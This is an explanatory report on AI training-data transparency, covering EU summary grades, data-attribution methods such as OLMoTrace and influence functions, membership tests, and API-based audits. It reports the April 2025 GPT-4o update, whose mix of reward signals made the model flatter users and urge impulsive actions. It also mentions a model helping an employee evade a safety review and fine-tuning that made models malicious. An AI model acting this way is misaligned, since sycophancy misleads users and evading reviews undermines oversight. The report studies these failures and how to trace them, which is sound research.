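In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the team's online index, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that apparently need a summary but don't have one. Four of these models are versions of IBM's Granite, although IBM had earned the highest score ever on the transparency index described in the previous section.

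The lab calls the list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it built Sol on Luna, it may not need a second one.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
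| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small open projects have the best grades, while most leading developers get a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, from Tech Policy Press, argues that if small projects can produce a summary, well-funded companies can too. This is a fair point about effort, but large companies have a harder task. A project that trained only on public datasets can answer "no" to the questions about private data and user data, and it loses no marks for leaving the follow-up fields empty. A large company may have hundreds of sources to describe and is more likely to face copyright lawsuits over what it admits.

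As of August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, and none of the developers had named the domains they scraped (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl but omitted the version. Common Crawl adds new crawls periodically, so a website owner needs the version to know which crawl to search. Some wording was too loose to rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had linked its summary from a general help page about the AI Act rather than from the model's documentation.

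The grades also have limits. One person scored each of the first summaries and a second checked the result, which is less independent than two people scoring separately. A single section can change a grade a lot. Apertus 1.5 got a C and a C+ in August because its developers said they had used crawlers but gave no details, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). By December, its grades were B+ and A+. More fundamentally, the assessors usually see only the document, so they can see when an answer is missing but not whether the answers given are accurate.

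A model with open weights does not necessarily have open training data. The summary for DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight model, gets a D+ on both measures. DeepSeek was also vague about earlier models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for explaining how it acquires data. DeepSeek had written that the training data for one base model consisted of "plain web pages and e-books", which doesn't let an author check whether a particular book was included.

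### A strong summary and a weak one

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is a strong example despite the gap about crawlers. It covers version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 is the weak example. Microsoft did not label it as the summary that the AI Act requires, but Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because its structure was close to the template's and a reader looking for the summary would probably think this was it.

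Apertus's Swiss developers name and link their large training datasets. A podcaster who wants to know whether Apertus was trained on her show can look for it in GigaSpeech, which contains about 10,000 hours of English speech from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. A website owner can look for their site in FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages.

The website owner also learns that the developers removed sites whose owners had barred at least one common AI crawler as of January 2025, including copies from crawls as old as 2013. An owner who opted out later cannot assume that the old copies are gone. The owner also cannot tell from the July 2026 version which crawlers the developers used, and so which ones to block.

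The developers also trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to reproduce long passages. On average, they exclude one token in 50 from those the model learns to predict, which interrupts any longer text it might otherwise memorise. An author who fails to get Apertus to recite a chapter therefore has little reason to conclude that the book was not in the training data.

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the training data summary for Phi-4 at 3.7% for transparency in the section on public datasets and zero in the section on scraping. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A rights holder can't learn from the summary which datasets to search or which crawlers to block.

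The Apertus summary gives a researcher who studies bias a good deal of useful information. It reports 17 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, with the amount in each language following its natural frequency on the web. It also reports that the developers put extra emphasis on law, medicine and science. They removed toxic text with a classifier whose training data is public. The researcher could test whether this filter discards harmless text in some dialects more often than in others, and whether the model then handles those dialects worse. The Phi-4 document would give her some general information about the model but little to suggest where a bias might come from, so she would have to start from the model's outputs.

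Someone affected by a particular decision learns very little from either document. If the bank from the first section had built its loan system on Apertus, the refused applicant could read that the model was trained on Swiss court decisions, but not why the bank turned her down. The bank's own lending records would matter more, and the developer's summary would not normally cover them. The Swiss developers state that they did not train the model on conversations with users, which may reassure someone who has confided in a chatbot. The Phi-4 document lacks the section that should cover user data.

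Most leading developers fall between these examples. The summary for GPT-5.5 scored about 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, it follows the template's structure but loses points mainly for high-level answers where the template encourages detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the data in similarly broad terms: public internet material, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

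### Lists of contents and reasons for choosing them

More detailed lists might not solve the problem. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, large AI companies run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these find new pages or prioritise them. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A list of domains would show the resulting imbalance, but not which rule caused it or whether anyone had considered a different one.

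Orr also objects that developers build datasets through trial, error and improvised decisions, then document the process as a neat sequence. Readers cannot see where developers could have chosen differently, and more detail about the dataset's contents would not help.

One reply is that a list is still a starting point. As Popular AI notes, a summary may give an illustrator a source and a collection period to investigate. Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, accepts that readers learn little from a single summary but sees value in comparing many. For instance, if one developer reports training on user conversations and another does not, a customer can act on the difference without knowing the reason.

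Orr calls lists insufficient rather than useless, so the two positions are compatible. Readers also need a list to check a developer's stated reasons. If a developer says it chose its data to represent many languages fairly, readers can verify that only by looking at the data. The Apertus summary offers some of both, since the developers name their datasets and briefly say what each one adds. California's law also requires reasons, but companies that are vague about their sources will probably be just as vague about their reasons.

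### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure at OpenAI provides a test of both positions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

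OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers, and the training system scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

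Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a user describes a bad business plan and the model tries two replies. The primary signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank reply wins:

frank: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

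If user ratings count for 50%, the frank reply scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.75, so training now favours flattery. Only the weighting has changed, since the replies, ratings and data sources are the same in both cases. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

A list of sources would not have revealed this cause. The EU template, which did not yet exist, has a question about training on user interactions and a field for human feedback, so a complete summary would have given a hint. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes user ratings as an established part of how the company teaches its models, so the answer might well have been "yes" both before and after the update, and the template does not cover how much the ratings count. Timing would also have been a problem, because OpenAI withdrew this version within days, and developers normally update a summary every six months unless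 new data requires a significant change sooner.

Orr's objection holds in this case. The useful information was about OpenAI's decisions, and even a perfect list of the training data would not include it. OpenAI disclosed several of these decisions. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

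OpenAI chose to publish this account after the failure, and outsiders have to take it on trust. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that the changes, when combined, "may have played a part". To test the explanation, a researcher could retrain the model with and without the new signal and compare how often each version flatters its users. The researcher would need OpenAI's training code, its reward signals and the model from before the update.

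## Tracing an output back to the training data

When a developer publishes its training data in full, outsiders can look for the text behind a particular answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the full data for its OLMo language models. Some methods search the data for passages that match the answer. Others estimate how the answer would have changed if the developer had left a document out. Matching is fast enough for anyone to use, but only the estimates address what caused the answer, and they are much less reliable.

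### Finding verbatim matches with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. The training data for the largest model the tool supported at launch contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

No computer could read all of this for every answer, so the tool relies on an index called a suffix array, which its developers prepare in advance. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end, and the index lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose that the entire training data were "the needle was built in 1962 for the fair". The last three of its nine suffixes would be:

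- the fair
- the needle was built in 1962 for the fair
- was built in 1962 for the fair

If an answer contains "the needle was tall", the phrase belongs just after "the needle was built" in the sorted list. The longest match in a sorted list is always with one of the two neighbouring entries. Here the entry before shares three words with the phrase and the entry after shares none, so the longest match is "the needle was". Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so even trillions of tokens take only about 40 steps.

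The tool processes an answer as follows:

1. Split the answer into tokens and, starting from each one, look up the longest stretch that occurs in the data.
2. Discard any stretch that breaks a word, runs past the end of a sentence or lies inside a longer match. The stretches that remain are called maximal spans.
3. Keep the most distinctive spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words.
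4. Fetch up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
5. Merge overlapping spans and rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question together with the answer.

Liu and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a server without specialised AI chips.

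In one trace, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and the tool found the whole phrase in the training data. Users could open the matching documents and, for most web pages, see the original address, which helps them judge whether the source is reliable. In another trace, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared verbatim in data from a late stage of training.

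Longer answers usually match the training data in pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reproduces a trace of a short biography of Celine Dion, in which the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The pieces can come from different pages, so the biography may have no single source. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so even a continuous highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

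### Presence in the data and cause of the answer

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to conclude that the document caused the answer or supports it. At least ten documents contain the Space Needle phrase, and many others presumably give the same fact in different words. If the developers had removed any one of them, OLMo would probably have written the same sentence. The documents may also be off topic. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the top-ranked document for each conversation, it judged only 63% of them relevant.

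Matches can also miss the part of an answer that someone wants explained. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by an OLMo model. Little of the text matched the training data, and most of the matches were in the reasoning around the judgment rather than in the judgment. They could show where some of the model's phrasing occurs in the training data, but not where its verdict came from.

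The absence of a match is weak evidence too, because small edits break verbatim matches. This matters to programmers, who may need to know whether an AI assistant has copied code under a restrictive licence. If the assistant copies a function but renames the variable "price" to "cost", every occurrence of the new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many files share.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how renaming affects the search for a code fragment's source. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and checked how high each search method ranked the true source. Their hybrid method first finds 100 candidates with similar overall content, then compares hashes of short character sequences,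 which survive renaming better than long matches do. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, so a method scores 100% if it always ranks the true source first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace does better on very short fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable. The comparison probably favors the hybrid method slightly, because its scores apparently come from tests that applied the renaming step to only half the fragments. But the gap at 60 tokens, roughly the length of a small function, is too large for this to explain.

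### Influence functions

Retraining a model without each document in turn is impractical, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. The technique comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to machine learning in 2017. The usual score is:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.
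- ∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on one training example. It is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.
- ∇L(test) is the same list for the output that needs explaining. The raised T means that it is laid out as a row, so that multiplying it by the rest of the formula gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table that records how each gradient entry changes as each weight changes, averaged over the training data. It describes how sharply the loss curves.
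- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move, which is shorter where the loss curves steeply.

The score estimates how fast the loss on the output would change if the training example counted for slightly more. A negative score means the example made the output more likely. Multiplying the score by −1/N estimates the effect of removing the example from a training set of N examples.

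For example, a model might have a single weight, θ, and always predict θ. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², training sets θ to the mean, which is 5. Without the 9, the model would have predicted 3.

The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1. Here we want the effect on the prediction rather than on the loss for a test example, so the gradient of θ, which is 1, replaces ∇L(test). The score is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4, and the estimated effect of removing the 9 is 4 × (−1/3) = −1.33. The actual effect is −2, because the prediction falls from 5 to 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

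| Number removed | New mean | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.33 |

The formula takes the slope at the current model and extends it in a straight line, but the real path curves. As the 9 counts for less, the 2 and the 4 make up more of what remains, and each further reduction moves the mean by more. When someone removes k of N numbers, the true change is N/(N − k) times the estimate. This ratio is 1.5 for removing one number out of three, almost exactly 1 for one out of a million, and 2 for half the data. The estimates still rank the three numbers correctly by importance, and researchers often need only the ranking.

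The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that the loss is a simple bowl with one lowest point, as in the example, but a neural network's loss does not have that shape. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore read the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a forecast of what retraining without the sentence would produce. The Hessian is also enormous, with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 4.5 quadrillion entries for the small, 67-million-weight model in their study. Researchers instead use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately.

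### Checking the estimates by retraining

Dai and colleagues tested whether influence scores pick out text that matters. They trained five small models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and measured how well the models had learned 15 rules of English grammar, for example that "patients" goes with "themselves", not "itself". For each rule, they ranked the training sentences by influence, set aside those that showed the rule directly, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. One such sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Then they retrained the models from scratch.

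For every rule and every model, removing the sentences selected by influence scores reduced accuracy more than removing a random group of similar sentences. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. The drop was also larger than the one from removing 60,000 sentences that shared vocabulary with the test questions, so the influence scores captured something that word matching missed.

The validation took 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours on AI chips, for models that are tiny by current standards. Dai and colleagues lacked the resources to do it at a larger scale. Their result concerns large groups of sentences and leaves open whether the scores predict the size of an effect or the importance of any single sentence.

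Other retraining tests have been less successful. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Deleting the top-ranked 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the worst clusters, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. Matlin and colleagues add that such success does not prove that the explanation behind the change was right.

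Yu, Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness under more controlled conditions in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They trained a model further on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a popular method that compresses gradients to save computation, recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. These drops are a serious problem for tracing facts in real training data, which repeats them constantly. Irrelevant documents written in the style of the test questions also reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

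Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes their signal. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key word a probability of 99%, this factor cuts that word's gradient to a hundredth. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods.

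The change of loss also helped in a retraining test on an existing set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. Simple word matching with BM25 still did well on the invented facts, partly because each fact had a distinctive name to match.

### How far the methods agree

If several methods identified the same documents, one could trust them more without retraining a model. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Between them, the methods use gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity measured by a separate model, and shared words. For each combination of model and task, every method scored the same 1,000 training documents.

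Methods that use the same kind of information often agreed, at least in part. Agreement across the four kinds was low, and the rankings from gradients and from text similarity had almost nothing in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only pairs of methods of the same kind consistently exceeded 75%, and the only pairs of different kinds to exceed 65% were those of a text-similarity method and a shared-words method.

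The results differ partly because the methods use different criteria for what makes two examples alike. Word matching often linked examples through instructions that recurred throughout the data. Methods based on gradients or similarity sometimes grouped a refusal of an unsafe request with a statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Their topics are unrelated, but in both the model declines to answer in the ordinary way.

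The study does not establish which method is right, and it covers only the later training of models with up to 8 billion weights. Even so, Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company in a copyright dispute could present a ranking in which the plaintiff's books hardly matter, even though another reputable method might rank them near the top. A list of influential documents therefore needs at least the name of the method that produced it, and preferably a second list from a different family of methods.

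### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

An influence score for a single answer tends to be higher for training examples with similar wording, so it is poorly suited to lasting tendencies such as sycophancy, which can be expressed in many different ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of an internal feature for a concept such as "evil". The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens that concept.

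Kowal and colleagues tested this on models that they had trained further on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. Ranking by concept scores reduced the malicious behaviour more than ranking by ordinary influence scores did. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a model substantially more malicious than training on the full mixture, which suggests that a small part of the data caused most of the malicious behaviour.

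The researchers also grouped the training examples by the features each one activated, which gave them a list of themes to read instead of thousands of documents. One model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and had also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. For this answer, ordinary influence scores pointed to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept scores pointed to historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and almost all of that influence came from the harmful half of the data.

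A simpler version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the feature. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, about a twentieth of the time influence functions needed. On a real collection of chatbot conversations, it selected 5% of the data, and training on that subset taught the model to follow instructions as well as training on the full set did, with less harmful behaviour. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples looked unlike the behaviour they caused, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Researchers most need help finding such examples because they are unlikely to think of checking them. All of these methods also require the researcher to name the concept in advance.

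### Working without the model

Verbatim matching needs only the answer and the training data, but influence and concept scores also require the model. An outsider with only the data can train a substitute, called a proxy model, and compute the scores on that. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of its data and checked whether the proxy's scores predicted which subsets would give higher outputs. On their scale, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

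The proxy's design mattered more than its size. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a proxy of the same design and size scored 0.169, one with two-thirds as many weights scored 0.165, and one with 3% as many scored 0.104. In a test with image models, two proxies of about the same size scored 0.277 and 0.099, and the better one had a design closer to the target's. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so API access adds little to this method.

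These results are encouraging for proxies but less so for attribution, since 0.169 is a low score for an outsider who has guessed the design exactly. Zhang and colleagues also note that their measure covers how a type of model responds to data in general. It does not show whether a proxy can explain what a particular trained model did, which is usually what an affected person wants to know.

Similarity search takes less compute, and it handles paraphrase better than verbatim matching does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that converts an output into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. Its developers chose this method because inverting the Hessian was intractable for a model of their size, and they do not claim to estimate what removing a passage would do. Similarity and gradient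 rankings have little in common, so a similar passage is worth investigating but does not establish that the passage influenced the output.

Developers could also build tracing into the model. *DebugLM* (2026) describes models trained with tags that mark each example's source, so that they can name the source of an answer. This could help with very short answers, which give a search almost nothing to match. On one test set, searching for the answers with BM25 never identified the right source. But the tags must be included during training, so the approach cannot help with models already trained without them.

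### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Most leading developers do not release their training data, and the summaries they publish rarely show whether a particular book is in it. An author can still try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that it predicts text from its training data better than other text. This requires log-probabilities, which many APIs do not provide.

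Tests for whether a text was in a model's training data are weak. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 of them on OLMo models, for which anyone can check the right answer. The best reached an AUROC of 0.68, which means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test scores the training text higher about 68% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts would catch only about 16% of the used ones. That would be very weak evidence in court. Carefully selected mathematical text was much easier to detect than other kinds, but this is of little help to a novelist trying to show that a book was used.

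A more basic problem is that a test can appear to work for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher takes news articles from before the model's cutoff date as the used texts and later articles as the unused ones. A program could separate the two by looking for recent names and events, without consulting the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that such "blind" methods can far outperform published membership tests on the tests' own benchmarks. Shi and colleagues found that the scores of tests that need no training examples shifted by up to 0.42 when the used and unused texts differed in kind, which is enough to make a useless test look excellent.

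Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a copy of the model that its developers saved partway through training. Text the model was trained on before that point counts as used, and text it was trained on only later counts as unused. Both come from the same pool, so a difference in the scores should reflect whether the model had been trained on the text. The method works only for models with public training data and saved intermediate copies, and a writer can check for a book in public data by searching it. A writer who tests a closed model has no comparable way to find out how often the test is wrong.

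## Testing a model through an API

Anyone with an API account can experiment on a model, even without seeing its training data, by sending pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and comparing the outputs. With enough pairs, researchers can establish what the model does and which parts of the input its answers depend on, but usually not how training made it that way. How much they can learn depends on what the API returns and whether the developer's terms allow the tests.

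### The steps of a query-only audit

Suppose that a lender asks a language model whether to approve each loan application, and a researcher suspects that the model favours older applicants. She can query the same model through its developer's API, as follows:

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the model approves 45-year-olds more often than 25-year-olds whose applications are otherwise identical". Choose the number of queries in advance, because someone who keeps testing until a gap appears will eventually find one.
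2. Write a varied set of applications and make two copies of each that differ only in age. The other details must be plausible at both ages, which rules out twenty years with one employer.
3. Make a further copy with a change that should not matter, such as a new street name. If this shifts the approval rate as much as age does, the age gap means little.
4. Fix the model version, system prompt and randomness settings, and check that the API serves the advertised model. Send the copies in random order, so that an unannounced update affects all the groups alike.
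5. Repeat with many different applications. Sending one application a thousand times would show precisely how the model treats that application and almost nothing about the others.
6. Estimate the gap and its margin of error.
7. Correct for the number of attributes tested.

Unless the lender shares its system prompt, the researcher is testing the model and not the lender's product.

Suppose that the model approves 60% of the older applicants and 52% of the younger ones, a gap of 0.08. With n applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap is:

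√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.52 × 0.48 / n)

In about 95% of such audits, the measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which gives these intervals:

| Queries per group | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

With 100 queries per group, the result is inconclusive because it is consistent with both no age gap and a gap of 20 points. With 1,000 per group, the confidence interval excludes zero. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so ten times as many queries shrink it only about threefold. The researcher needs about 600 queries per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

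This formula treats the two groups as unrelated and so ignores the matching. Suppose that, in 100 pairs, the model approves both applicants 50 times, neither 38 times, only the older one 10 times and only the younger one twice. The approval rates are still 60% and 52%, but the standard error is now smaller:

√((0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08²) / 100) ≈ 0.034

The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15, so even 100 pairs can be enough if the model seldom changes its answer within a pair.

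A researcher who tests 20 unrelated attributes at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model ignores all of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each attribute needs a p-value below 0.25%. The gap measured with 1,000 queries per group has a p-value of about 0.03%, well below that threshold.

All these figures describe the applications the researcher wrote. If most of them were borderline, she will probably find a larger gap than exists among the lender's real applicants, many of whom are easy cases.

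### Tracing one answer to part of the input

Researchers can also use matched inputs to explain a single odd answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 model. A user had asked it to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 replies. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

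Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. One AI model reads another's replies to real users' prompts, picks out something unexpected and runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it, each with an edited prompt. A separate judge checks whether the results support the explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one, a model had helped an employee evade a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a model had turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user wrote of being "hooked on" acceptance. When the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love", the story stayed a comedy.

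The measured effect of each edit is solid evidence, but the explanation built on it is less certain. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause. They also found that trivial rewording can change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason, so some effects may have no useful explanation.

### An audit of simulated clinical networks

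The loan audit starts from a suspected problem. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether an AI model could find a problem nobody had pointed out, and whether seeing the weights would help.

Researchers simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a network of 209 weights to predict death within a month. They deliberately under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated this group's risk. If an unbiased network would give a woman in this group a 50% risk of death, this network would give her about 17%.

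Liu and Yang asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to list any groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics. Astra could run Python. In three runs it could also read the weights, and in the other three it could only submit invented patients and receive predictions. Astra fitted a simple model in which each characteristic adds its own amount to the risk, then looked for patients whose predictions differed from the simple model's. It found the right group in all six runs, with almost exactly the right boundaries. On a comparison network trained on correct records, it raised a false alarm in one of six runs, in which it had access to the weights.

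Astra's results depended more on computing power than on access to the weights. When Liu and Yang put the weights in the prompt but removed the calculator, Astra found the group in at most two of three runs. In separate tests, Astra recovered hidden relationships as accurately from queries as from the weights, on networks of up to 38,401 weights.

A hospital could therefore audit a supplier's model of this kind without asking for the weights, but the result may not hold for larger systems. Six successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. The patients were simulated, and the hidden group had a simple form. Nine of the network's eleven inputs are yes-or-no questions with only 512 combinations, so an auditor can cover nearly all the combinations, which nobody can do with a language model's prompts.

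A simple script, also limited to queries, found the group in under a second. It set the age boundary at 70 instead of 65, so its group overlapped with the true one by only about half. The script did as well as two of the other GPT models tested and better than another, but was less precise than Astra. The comparison favours the script because Liu and Yang already knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote it.

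Query access may match weight access only for auditors who can make many queries. Liu and Yang cite a study of small radiotherapy-planning networks in which a model with no calculator and a limited number of queries did worse than one that read the weights.

### What a richer API adds

An ordinary API returns little more than text. To find out what else outside researchers need, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Only six of the papers relied on an API alone, and none of those was about how models work inside. Seven interviewees, all academics, said a lack of access was a major influence on which projects they took on.

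Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would add five things to ordinary querying: log-probabilities with control over how the software picks words, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models, and more information about each model. They left out activations and weights, which they considered too sensitive to share while the methods for using them were still immature.

With log-probabilities, a researcher can need far fewer queries. Suppose the loan model answers with one word, and the log-probability of "approve" is −0.51 for the older applicant and −0.65 for the younger. These correspond to probabilities of 60% and 52%, so two queries are enough to measure a gap that would otherwise take hundreds of repeated answers. The researcher can also see that the gap doesn't change the decision if the lender's software always takes the most likely word, because that word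 is "approve" for both applicants. The researcher still needs to test many different applications, and the method is harder to use when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the log-probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote that time.

Some APIs allow prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. A researcher might prefill "Decision:" so that the next word is the verdict, which makes the verdict's log-probability easy to find.

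Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, who wanted to study how models respond to further training, had to give up any project for which fine-tuning was impractical. Interviewees also wanted to know what algorithm the developer's fine-tuning service used, because without that information they could not properly compare the effects of fine-tuning on different models.

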